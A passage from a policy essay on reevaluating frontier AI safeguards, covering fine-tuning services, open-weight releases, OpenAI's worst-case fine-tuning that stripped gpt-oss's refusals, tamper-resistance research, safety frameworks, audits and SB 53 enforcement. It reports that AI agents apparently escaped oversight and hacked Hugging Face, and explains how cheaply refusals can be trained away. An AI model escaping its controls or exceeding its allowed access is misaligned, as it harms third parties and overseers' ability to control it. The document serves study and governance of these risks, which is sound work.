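Hacker and Holweg also recommend keeping the original model for comparison. If the original passes a standard test and the modified copy fails, they would generally attribute the fault to the modification. For refusals, this places too little responsibility on the developer. If a few thousand harmless examples can undo a safeguard, it was already fragile when the developer sold the service. Hacker and Holweg argue elsewhere in the paper that original providers often do not know about fine-tuning by others. That is true of downloaded weights,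 but not when customers upload their data to the developer for fine-tuning.

The original developer should be mainly responsible for the safeguards on fine-tuned copies that run on its own servers, because it can test those copies, keep the filters running, and refuse or withdraw service. Its reevaluation should cover the fine-tuning service as a whole. It should check every copy quickly and try thoroughly to break the safeguards on a sample of them.

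The customer is better placed to know what the copy is for, who will use it and whether it works safely in that setting, so it should be responsible for those things. It should also report misuse promptly. According to Orrick, the AI Act does not require modifiers to pass information back to the original provider, so providers should write such duties into their contracts, along with audit rights and limits on the kinds of fine-tuning allowed. A contract can also make the customer cover fines caused by its own breach. That may encourage honesty, but the developer should keep testing, because compensation is worth very little after a catastrophe.

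Responsibility is harder to assign when a separate cloud company hosts the copy. The Commission treats the company that develops and uploads a model, rather than the owner of the site that stores it, as the provider, and New York excludes companies that only host. SB 1047 would have required operators of large computing clusters to assess whether a customer intended to train a covered model, but only if the customer used enough computing power to train one. The law firm's job would have been far too small to qualify, since the smallest cluster the bill covered could, in theory, have finished it in 0.6 seconds.

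A cloud host may know little about what a model can do, so it is a poor choice to carry out the whole reevaluation. But it controls the computers, so it can turn off the filters, keep or delete the logs, and cut off an account. Its duty could be limited to running the safeguards the developer specifies with every modified copy and letting the developer test that they work.

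## What can reevaluation do once the weights are public?

Once people can download a model's weights, its developer can keep testing the model but can no longer act on most of what it finds. The developer therefore has to make the decisive assessment before publication, and has to assume that somebody will remove the safeguards. It can still use later reviews to guide what it publishes next and to warn the people who have to deal with the models it has already published.

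### What the developer gives up

A developer cannot recall published weights, put filters around them or switch them off. It can publish a corrected version, but anyone who wants to exploit the flaw will keep the old one. The developer also stops learning about misuse, because private copies send back no logs.

Mistakes before launch therefore do much more harm when the weights are public. Suppose two developers each overlook the same dangerous ability. The first hosts its model, and notices and blocks the problem 20 days after launch. The second has published the weights, and its model stays useful to attackers for 18 months, until better ones replace it. Attackers get 20 days with the first model and about 550 with the second, or about 27 times as long. The second developer would have to make such mistakes about one twenty-seventh as often to expose the public to no more danger than the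 first.

Some protection remains after the weights are published. Many people run an open-weight model without modifying it, so its refusals stay in place, and a company that builds a product on one can add its own classifiers. These safeguards prevent accidents and some casual misuse, but they don't stop the users SB 1047's drafters had in mind, who set out to remove them.

### Testing the model an attacker would make

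Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, point out that developers of earlier open models, such as Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, estimated potential harm by reporting how often the model refused unsafe requests. Refusal rates measure the published model's behavior, but a determined attacker will use a modified version. The researchers, who work at OpenAI, therefore built such a version of gpt-oss-120b themselves before the company published the weights in August 2025.

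They imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training software, relevant data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. Using OpenAI's own training methods, they first trained the model to stop refusing. They then trained separate versions to be as capable as possible in biology, with the help of a web browser, and in hacking. OpenAI has not released any of these versions.

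The harmful training easily removed the model's refusals. Its refusal rate on unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, and it did about as well as before on a general science test. On a biology test that asked for long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, the published model scored zero because it refused to answer. A developer that tested only this version would have recorded that score. After the harmful training, the model outscored the human experts, who got roughly 20%.

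The researchers compared the modified model with OpenAI's hosted model o3 and with the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. In the biology tests, o3 was also run without refusals.

| Test | Modified gpt-oss against o3 | Modified gpt-oss against open models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unwritten laboratory know-how | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published lab protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek |
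| Long answers on biological threats | Worse | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting unpublished lab protocols | Worse | Clearly better |
| Four outside biology tests, on average | About equal | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek with a browser |
| Professional hacking challenges | Worse | Not compared |
| Simulated computer networks | Both failed completely without hints | Not compared |

OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", the level in its safety framework at which a model could give novices meaningful help with a known biological threat. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the modified model did not reach High in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. On most of the biology tests, some other open model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level. These findings contributed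 to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

Harmful training made little difference to how well the model could hack. The original model had never refused in those tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Its mistakes were general: it managed its time badly, misused its tools and abandoned promising approaches. The researchers estimated that it would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve three quarters of the professional challenges. An attacker searching a copy of the software for flaws could make that many attempts, but someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live network probably could not.

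This study could overstate the risk from gpt-oss in some ways and understate it in others. OpenAI did not give the rival open models the same harmful training, so the comparison probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss added to what attackers already had. But the researchers had fairly little training data, used simple tools, and did not try putting back the biology documents they had filtered out, so a patient attacker might produce a more capable model than they did. The study is therefore better evidence that gpt-oss added little in August 2025 than that nobody could ever make it dangerous.

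OpenAI also had a smaller margin than the comparison with o3 suggests. In July 2025, a month before it published gpt-oss, the company began treating another hosted model, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. Wallace and colleagues warned that if progress continued, even small open models might reach that level. A developer that wants to publish a model at the end of 2026 needs new tests, because a leading open model can no longer plausibly be described as weaker than o3.

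The study tested the three Chinese models as their developers had published them. It therefore gives a worst case only for gpt-oss, and a refusal rate published by the other developers would not provide one for their models. Anyone with enough computing power and expertise can run a worst-case test on public weights without asking permission, so this kind of reevaluation depends less on the developer's cooperation than most others do.

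### Can the weights resist tampering?

Publication would be less risky if removing a safeguard from the weights took more effort than most attackers could manage. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Tamirisa and colleagues tried to train this resistance into the model. During training, they repeatedly simulated an attacker's fine-tuning and adjusted the weights so that the simulated attack achieved less. They reported that the safeguards survived hundreds of fine-tuning steps, each of which adjusts the weights once.

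That December, Qi and colleagues re-examined this method and a similar one in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They found that a defence that looked durable could fail after small changes to the attack, such as shuffling the training examples or choosing a different random seed. The original tests had shown that the safeguards resisted particular attacks, but readers could easily conclude that they resisted fine-tuning in general.

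Filtering the training data has held up better. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on data filtered to remove material that could help someone create a biological threat. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about such threats, more than ten times what defences added after training could withstand. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

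Ten thousand steps sounds like a lot of work, but the computing is cheap. By the usual estimate of six operations for each parameter and token, the longest attack took

6 × (6.9 × 10^9) × (3 × 10^8) ≈ 1.2 × 10^19 operations.

At the price implied by SB 1047's thresholds, a dollar for every 10^18 operations, that costs about $12. Training a trillion-parameter model on the same amount of text would cost about $1,800. Both figures are far below the seven-figure budget that OpenAI assumed. Getting the text is harder than paying for the training, since 300 million tokens is as much as 2,250 novels, and somebody has to find the right documents and know which are correct. A filter therefore protects best against people who lack expertise, who are also the people a model could help most.

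Filtering the training data protects much less well against someone who already has the documents. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information when a user put it in the prompt or a search tool supplied it, so an attacker doesn't need to change the weights. This matters more now that people routinely connect models to the web, because a search engine can supply information that the training data left out.

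OpenAI's experience suggests that filtering also has to be thorough. It had removed hazardous biosecurity material from gpt-oss's training data and cut several other biology datasets by about half. The researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been reduced this way. After training refusals out of both models, they found that gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict, so the remaining half of the data was apparently enough to reach that level. They found this somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that an attacker might not gain much by adding more biology data either.

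Researchers have since tried to make filtering less dependent on finding every bad document. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (December 2025), Shilov and colleagues steered unwanted knowledge into one part of a model's weights during training, then deleted that part. Restoring the knowledge took seven times as many fine-tuning steps as it did after an established unlearning method. They tested the approach on small models, and it has the same gap as filtering.

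The Frontier Model Forum describes another possibility, in which a developer uses a frontier model to train a specialised one that is good at, say, medical diagnosis but lacks the knowledge needed to build a biological weapon. It is unclear how well this would stop people from rebuilding the missing abilities, and a developer would need a separate model for each purpose. But releasing the specialised model openly would give the public something useful without giving them the whole frontier model.

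None of these methods offers much protection against hacking. Hacking mostly takes the skills of a good programmer who can work through a long task, and no developer would filter those out. The modified gpt-oss failed at hacking because it was not yet good enough at long tasks in general. As open models improve at ordinary software work, they will also improve at hacking, even without harmful training, and users may not need to remove any refusals.

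### What a later review can still change

The developer's next release is the easiest thing to change. Suppose a review a year after publication finds that people can now strip the model's refusals in minutes, or that better tools have made it useful for attacks it couldn't help with before. The developer cannot repair the published model, but it can filter the next one's training data more thoroughly, publish a less capable version or keep the weights private. To detect such changes, reviewers need to repeat the worst-case test with current tools and training methods, because rerunning the old test would only confirm the old result.

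Staged access lets a developer do some of this reevaluation before it publishes the weights, which it can't undo. It can host the model for three months, watch what people do with it, pay outsiders to attack it, and then decide whether to publish. Suppose there is a 5% chance that testing before launch missed a serious danger, and that three months of hosting would reveal 60% of such dangers. If nothing turns up, the chance that the model has a serious danger falls to about 2% (0.05 × 0.4, divided by the 97% chance that nothing turns up). Three months is a modest delay for that reduction, though a developer whose rivals publish every few weeks may disagree. Testers also have to fine-tune the model during the hosting period, or it will reveal only what users can do while the safeguards are in place.

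Hosts can take some steps that the developer cannot. A site that distributes weights can take down a modified copy whose creator advertises it for weapons work, and a cloud company can refuse to run that copy. Hosts need to know what to look for, so a developer that finds a serious problem should tell the main hosts before it tells the public.

Defenders can often do more than either. The Frontier Model Forum counts information sharing, early warning and support for defensive research among the safeguards a developer can provide, although these protect the likely targets without changing the model. If a review shows that an open model can now find a certain kind of software flaw, the developer can use the model to look for such flaws, report them and give companies time to fix them. A warning about biology is harder to act on because human bodies can't be updated the way software can. Firms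 that make DNA to order might still respond by screening their customers more carefully.

Incident reporting works badly for open models under current law because California and New York do not treat permitted changes to a model's weights as incidents. A developer would normally have something to report only after a modified copy had caused a catastrophe, and might learn of it from the news. Under a rule better suited to open weights, developers would report when they or credible outsiders find through testing that a modified copy has crossed a danger threshold, which could happen before anyone is harmed.

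### How much time do closed models buy?

Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best models by about three months on average. At the end of 2026, the best open models are mostly Chinese and still some months behind. At METR's rate of growth in task length, the leading models can handle tasks 1.8 times as long as models three months behind them can, and 3.2 times as long as models six months behind.

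The safeguards on a hosted model become less useful once an open model has the same abilities. If a hosted model acquires a dangerous ability in January and an open model matches it in July, the hosted model's filters will have kept that ability from most attackers for six months. The delay can be valuable if somebody uses it to repair vulnerable software or improve screening, but otherwise attackers get the same help later. A developer of hosted models should therefore include the best open models in its reevaluations, partly to estimate how long its filters will remain useful.

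### The case against publishing, and the case for it

The case against publishing a frontier model's weights has three premises: people can remove the safeguards cheaply, nobody can recall the copies, and the model without safeguards would seriously help someone who wants to cause great harm. OpenAI's test supports the first premise, and hardly anyone disputes the second. The third has to be shown separately for each model. OpenAI had reasonable evidence that it was false for gpt-oss, so publishing the weights was defensible even though the safeguards were easy to remove.

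Research is a strong reason to publish some models. The experiments that showed how harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals used open-weight models because the researchers needed to change the weights and examine the models' internals. Much of the work on tamper resistance also used open-weight models. If only the largest companies could do this research, outsiders would be unable to check many of their claims. This is a reason to have good open models, but not to publish every frontier model, because a model a year behind is enough for many experiments and developers can give vetted researchers access to a newer one.

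Competition is the reason companies stress most. According to Masnick, who writes for the technology blog Techdirt, Nvidia organised an open letter in July 2026 in favour of keeping open-weight models available, after the Trump administration considered banning or limiting them. OpenAI and Google signed a few days after the letter came out, but Anthropic, which had never released an open-weight model, did not. Masnick accused Anthropic of claiming to oppose a ban while wanting to prohibit whatever makes such models good. All of these companies have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to people who run their own models, and Anthropic sells access to hosted ones.

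Open models let small firms build products without depending on a rival. A ban in one country would not stop developers elsewhere from publishing, so it would achieve less than its supporters hope. Publishing a dangerous model can still do harm, because American developers publish some of the models that attackers could not get otherwise.

The privacy argument for open weights is harder to answer. A hospital that runs a model on its own computers does not have to send patients' records to anyone, and no reviewer at an AI company will read them. But a criminal gets the same privacy, and monitoring that could protect people from the criminal would also expose the hospital. Hospitals rarely need the most capable model, and a somewhat less capable open one would usually do. Privacy is therefore a good argument for open models in general but a weaker one for open models at the frontier.

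In practice, release decisions depend mostly on marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what people can already get. If a would-be attacker can already download three similar models, a fourth changes very little, and withholding it deprives honest users of the model while barely improving safety. Wallace and colleagues gave this comparison more weight for gpt-oss than OpenAI had in earlier releases because the company could not intervene after release.

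The comparison is only as reliable as its list of alternatives. An open model without safeguards clearly belongs on the list, but a hosted model belongs there only to the extent that attackers can get past its filters. OpenAI used o3 without refusals as an upper limit on what someone might extract from a hosted model through jailbreaks. This makes sense as a measure of ability, but it overstates what attackers already have, because the better o3's safeguards worked, the less of its ability attackers could use. A developer that says its filters work well therefore cannot also cite the filtered model as evidence that an unfiltered one adds nothing.

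The argument also fails when developers apply it repeatedly. Suppose a model becomes seriously useful to a novice at a score of 60 on some test, and the best open model scores 40. Each new release adds four points, and each developer correctly says that its model is only slightly better than the best open one. The fifth release reaches 60, the level all the developers wanted to avoid, even though each decision looked reasonable. Wallace and colleagues saw this danger and recommended that developers also consider absolute risk.

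That recommendation should be a firm rule. Below a set level of danger, marginal risk is a sensible guide, and most open releases have probably deserved to pass on that basis. Above that level, a developer should not publish unless it can show, with worst-case tests of both models, that an equally dangerous one is already freely downloadable. Even with this exception, one careless release would give other developers an excuse to publish, so the first developer to release a model above that level carries most of the responsibility. The test before publication therefore deserves more outside scrutiny than any review afterward.

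### What the SAFE AI Act would mean for open weights

Under the draft SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would test each model before its release, so most of the effort would come at the right time for open models. The announcement of the outline from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office does not mention open weights. It quotes Celeste Maloy, the Republican sponsor, as saying that companies should show "they've done their homework before those systems go into wide use".

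How much the bill would restrict open weights depends mainly on which version of the model the evaluators test. If they test only what the developer intends to publish, a model with strong refusals could pass even though users could remove those refusals within hours. If they test what an attacker could make of the model, refusal training would not help, and a sufficiently capable model could pass only if the developer hosted it instead of releasing the weights. Opponents would be right to say that the second test amounts to a ban on open release above a certain level of danger, but it would not restrict open models below that level.

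Evaluators should assess each model in the form in which attackers will be able to use it, and the bill would be clearer if it required this. If hosted and open models had to meet the same standard, a lenient one would let open models pass because of safeguards that will not last, while a severe one would make hosted models fail for weaknesses their developers can control.

The bill's emergency power to stop a dangerous model would add little for open models. The Commerce Secretary's order could take effect within hours for a hosted model. For an open one, it could apply to the developer's own service and perhaps the large American hosts, but it could not recall copies people had already downloaded. Licensing has the same limit. Hashim and colleagues describe the licensing system in Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act as in effect formalising the Trump administration's current approach. A regulator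 can let a hosted model's licence expire, but letting an open model's licence expire would not remove the downloaded copies.

Congress would also have trouble reaching the developers who publish most of the leading open models. Evaluators can work inside a company in San Francisco, but a laboratory in Hangzhou or Beijing is unlikely to let them in. American officials could still download a model's weights on the day of publication, run the worst-case test themselves and warn hosts and defenders of the results. This would be too late to stop the release, but it would give defenders some time to prepare.

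## Who checks that a reevaluation was real?

In the United States, developers do most of the checking. An outsider could tell a real reevaluation from a signed form by looking at evidence such as dated test results and changes to the safeguards. But outsiders have no routine right to see most of it, and prosecutors who can demand it usually do so only after something has gone wrong.

### What a real review leaves behind

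Two developers could publish identical announcements that they had reviewed their safeguards and found them adequate, even if one had paid a team to attack its classifiers for six weeks and the other had only held a meeting. Both could also comply with the yearly review required in California and New York, which covers only the framework.

Dated test results would show whether a reevaluation was real. A useful result lists the model version, the tools and safeguards that were switched on, the hours the attackers spent and the safeguards they bypassed. Without the date and version, a reader can't tell whether the developer tested the model now on sale or the one it launched in January.

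A record of changes also helps if it states the reason for each change and names the person who approved it. Developers can write such a record afterwards to suit the outcome, so it is stronger evidence if they file each entry with someone else when they make the change.

The most convincing evidence is a decision that had a downside for the company, like Anthropic's pause in releasing new advanced models in November 2026. A long series of reviews that change nothing should make readers suspicious. If a genuine quarterly review has a 30% chance of finding something to fix, eight in a row will find nothing only about 6% of the time (0.7^8). A box-ticking review never finds anything, so eight clean reviews in a row are about 17 times as likely if the reviews are box-ticking than if they are genuine. The 30% is a guess, and it is probably too high for an old model that few people still attack.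 A company could also make token changes to look diligent, so each change should address a particular test result.

Finally, outside testers need enough access to repeat some of the work, though they don't have to repeat all of it. If four of a developer's 20 published results were misleading, a tester who reran five at random would have a 72% chance of picking at least one of them.

### What the frameworks promise

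*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scores the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each criterion gets a score from 0 to 100%, and firm commitments score higher than phrases like "we may consider". The criteria fall into four equally weighted dimensions: identifying risks, analysing them (including how much risk the company will accept), treating them with safeguards and monitoring, and governance (who decides and who checks).

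| Dimension | Median company | Best company | Best score on every criterion combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identification | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Treatment | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

The last column describes an imaginary company that copied the strongest commitment any of the twelve had made on each criterion. Its overall score would be three times the median, so most companies could promise much more by adopting commitments that others have already made. The gap is widest in governance, where banks and nuclear operators have used board committees and internal auditors for decades.

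The twelve companies' scores on checking safeguards are among the more worrying. Anthropic and OpenAI scored highest on monitoring whether safeguards remain effective, at 43% each, while six companies scored 10% or less. Ten companies scored 10% or less on letting third parties repeat their safeguard tests. All twelve scored zero on promising to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression.

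These scores measure what companies promise, so a company would score badly if its good practices were unpublished, and could score well while breaking its promises. xAI, for instance, released its model Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework had committed it to sharing test results. The benchmark is deliberately demanding. SaferAI, where the researchers worked, had helped to write the framework of the third-placed company, G42. The ranking is also partly out of date, because the study covers Anthropic's policy of May 2025, which the company has since replaced. The ranking matters less than the finding that no company promised not to interfere with outside evaluators.

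### When a review loosens the rules

Two companies revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were scoring them, and both weakened some commitments without clear justification. In February 2025, xAI committed to having outsiders attack its safeguards. By August it had dropped that commitment and said only that it "may" give vetted outsiders unredacted versions of its publications. It had also dropped the specific capability thresholds in its draft. Grok 4, released a month earlier, exceeded those thresholds on cybersecurity tests.

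Google DeepMind's change affects reevaluation even more directly. Version 2.0 of its framework stated that the safety case "will be updated through red-teaming" and revised threat models. In version 3.0, safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary". Version 2.0 also listed the evidence that monitoring should draw on, including misuse attempts and continued testing of safeguards. Version 3.0 reduced that list to "post-market monitoring".

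Neither revision proves that a company tested less. Google DeepMind might have simplified the document and kept the same procedures, but outsiders can't tell without a reason for each change. In February 2026, Anthropic made a larger retreat than either of these when it removed its promise to pause unilaterally, but it published its reasoning at length, so readers could at least dispute it.

Required reviews give a company regular chances to reconsider every safeguard, including the ones that cost it money. Customers complain when a filter blocks harmless work, and staff can count those complaints, but staff rarely see the misuse that a filter failed to stop. A reviewer who relies on the available evidence will therefore tend to loosen safeguards.

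Relaxing a safeguard is sometimes right. A developer may have blocked a whole subject because it lacked a precise filter, which it has since built. New tests may show that a model is less capable than the developer feared, or an equally capable model without safeguards may be free to download. In each case the old safeguard prevents little harm and still gets in the way of legitimate users.

The developer should have to run the same attack tests before and after a change, with enough requests to detect whether the safeguard got weaker. If a filter misses 2% of dangerous requests and a change doubles that to 4%, a test with 100 requests would typically find two misses before and four after, a difference that could easily be chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the 5% significance level, the developer would need about 1,100 requests each time, or fewer if it used the same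 requests twice.

SB 53 requires a developer to justify material changes to its framework, but not changes to a filter. A developer can therefore weaken a filter without changing the framework, unless it has committed otherwise in the framework.

### Who does the checking

| Checker | What they can see | What they can force | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company staff | Nearly everything, including unpublished tests | Little, unless managers or the board act | The company controls their careers |
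| Paid auditors | What the contract allows | Nothing, though they can refuse to sign | The company chooses and pays them |
| Government testing institutes | The models that companies give them | Nothing, under voluntary agreements | Companies can withhold a model |
| Regulators and prosecutors | Documents they can legally demand; in the EU, models too | Fines and court or regulatory orders | They often learn of problems late |

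Staff are usually the first to know when a review was a formality. SB 53 protects some of those who report it, but late amendments narrowed who qualifies, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). Company policies vary. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic 90% for anonymous reporting and protection against retaliation. OpenAI got 25% because its framework mentioned a whistleblower policy but did not promise that nobody would retaliate.

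Outside auditors are somewhat independent, but they can check only what their contract covers. In its May 2025 policy, Anthropic promised an outside compliance review about once a year, limited to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer with that scope can establish that Anthropic tested its classifiers on time, but not whether the classifiers work.

Government institutes can test the substance of a reevaluation, and developers don't pay their staff. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May that the Commerce Department had signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic already had agreements. But The Next Web noted that companies can withdraw at any time, and no statute required testing before release. A company can also withhold a model, as Anthropic did with Mythos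 5.1 in the UK.

The public may not learn what the government's checks involve, either. In August the White House reviewed a framework for vetting frontier models with several companies and had no plans to publish it, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). If officials announce that a model passed, nobody outside the White House and those companies can judge how hard it was to pass.

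Only regulators and courts can compel a developer to cooperate, and developers disagree about how much power a checker should have. Under the federal framework that OpenAI proposed in 2026, the evaluator could not block a deployment. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) compared this framework with Anthropic's proposal and pointed out that Anthropic's would let the government block or reverse deployments that fail its tests. The power to reverse a deployment matters most for reevaluation, because people are already using the model by then.

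In September, after its agents had hacked Hugging Face, OpenAI asked Congress to require common protocols for independent assessment and an alignment evaluation before deployment, according to *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026). The company also backed four California bills, on independent evaluation, standards for auditors, screening for biological threats and children's use of chatbots. Governor Newsom signed two of them on 8 September.

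### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checking. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the problems it finds get fixed. An outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls independently, and a committee of independent directors receives reports from everyone involved.

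The accord gave no dates, but the companies agreed on some with the administration on 3 December. By then, the White House was listing SpaceX as the sixth company. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) gives the dates.

| By | What each company is to do |
| --- | --- |
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety-monitoring team; engage an outside auditor; announce a plan and schedule for its technical controls |
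| 31 January 2027 | Bring its own minimum standards for those controls into force; try to convene a committee of independent directors to review how well it has kept to the accord |

All of this remains voluntary. Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. Each company picks its own auditor, and the auditor has no deadline. The five commitments don't include publishing the auditor's findings.

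The dates also fall in an awkward order. A company may hire its auditor a month before it has minimum standards to audit against, and its board committee could meet to review compliance on the day those standards take effect. At that first meeting, the committee can check that the company has set up a system, but it will probably have no evidence that the system works.

The accord might also miss the users SB 1047 was meant to address. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, the controls to be announced in December are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". An auditor could examine that thoroughly without checking whether a customer can jailbreak the model. The biological and chemical risks in the September text give companies a reason to include jailbreaks in the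 auditor's contract, but do not oblige them to.

SB 53 does not require an outside audit, whereas SB 1047 would have required one every year. A company could make its promise enforceable by writing the audit into its SB 53 framework, which would be an easy way to show that the commitment was serious.

### Complaints and enforcement under SB 53

The first public complaint came within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect. In February 2026 a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments, and therefore the law, by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Nolan (2026) reported the allegation for Fortune, and OpenAI told the magazine it was "confident" it had complied.

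A more detailed complaint followed in September. In its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, OpenAI said it would assess each new model and assign it a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, found no tiers in the documents for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra, and alleged at least three violations of SB 53 during the year, according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026).

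OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance. It described its older Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and the newer document as an explanation of how its practices match particular regulations. That is a partial answer. OpenAI did rate Astra's hacking ability under the older framework, but that framework has no category for loss of control, as the Midas Project pointed out, and OpenAI had been warning about that danger all summer.

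OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately, in which case its main failure was not disclosing them. Otherwise, it skipped a step it had promised to take. Outsiders can't tell which from the published documents, even though the law's purpose is to let them see how developers manage these risks.

Neither complaint appears to have led to a penalty under SB 53. The most OpenAI could owe is also uncertain, because the law allows up to $1 million per violation and Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as one. The maximum could be $3 million if each of the three releases without tiers is a violation, or $12 million if each of the twelve missing tiers is.

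California has taken OpenAI to court over the Hugging Face hack, which SB 53 did not cover. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called the omission a mistake. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI asked the state to strengthen the law, which it had originally opposed.

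Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation that month. He served OpenAI with a subpoena on 29 September (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026) and sued on 16 November. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The complaint accuses OpenAI of assuring the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while ignoring or missing signs that agents had escaped. OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face, days later.

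OpenAI responded that it had improved safety since the summer, according to the Wall Street Journal report *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026). The court has not yet decided whether the allegations are true.

The complaint accuses OpenAI of removing safeguards itself for its experiments, so the case differs from a jailbreak. But it shows how a prosecutor can test a company's claims about its own oversight, by subpoenaing the logs, test dates and internal warnings that no published framework contains. If a developer has only signed forms instead of an honest record of its reevaluations, it will have to explain why.

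### Can outside checks be trusted?

Audits tend to become routine, with the auditor reusing last year's checklist and the company repeating its answers. A checklist still catches missed steps, and an auditor using OpenAI's framework would have quickly noticed the missing risk tiers. But to find out whether safeguards work, the auditor also has to rerun some tests, chosen without warning, and try attacks that were not on last year's list.

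A harder problem is that testers depend on the companies they test. A developer can pick a lenient or unskilled auditor and decline to renew the contract of one who finds too much. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring can't detect badly chosen auditors. Government institutes don't need developers' fees, but they still depend on developers for access to the model.

Laws can remove some of this dependence. New York will charge large developers for the running costs of its new AI office. A state could pay auditors from a similar fund, assign them itself, and give them fixed terms and a right to publish. The EU's Code of Practice already bars signatories from retaliating against independent evaluators who follow the rules. These measures would not increase the number of people able to attack a frontier model, many of whom probably hope to work for a developer one day. Some dependence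 will therefore remain, which is a reason to have more than one kind of checker.

Disclosing weaknesses can also help attackers. If a report explains how testers beat a filter, attackers can use the same method until the developer fixes the problem. The public needs only the date, the hours testers spent, how serious the result was and whether the developer has fixed it. The full report can go to a regulator. Even the news that a bypass exists may encourage people to look for it, so the developer of a hosted model should have a short time to fix the fault before publishing anything. A developer can't fix copies of a model that people have already downloaded, so in that case the public should hear once the hosts and likely targets have had time to act.
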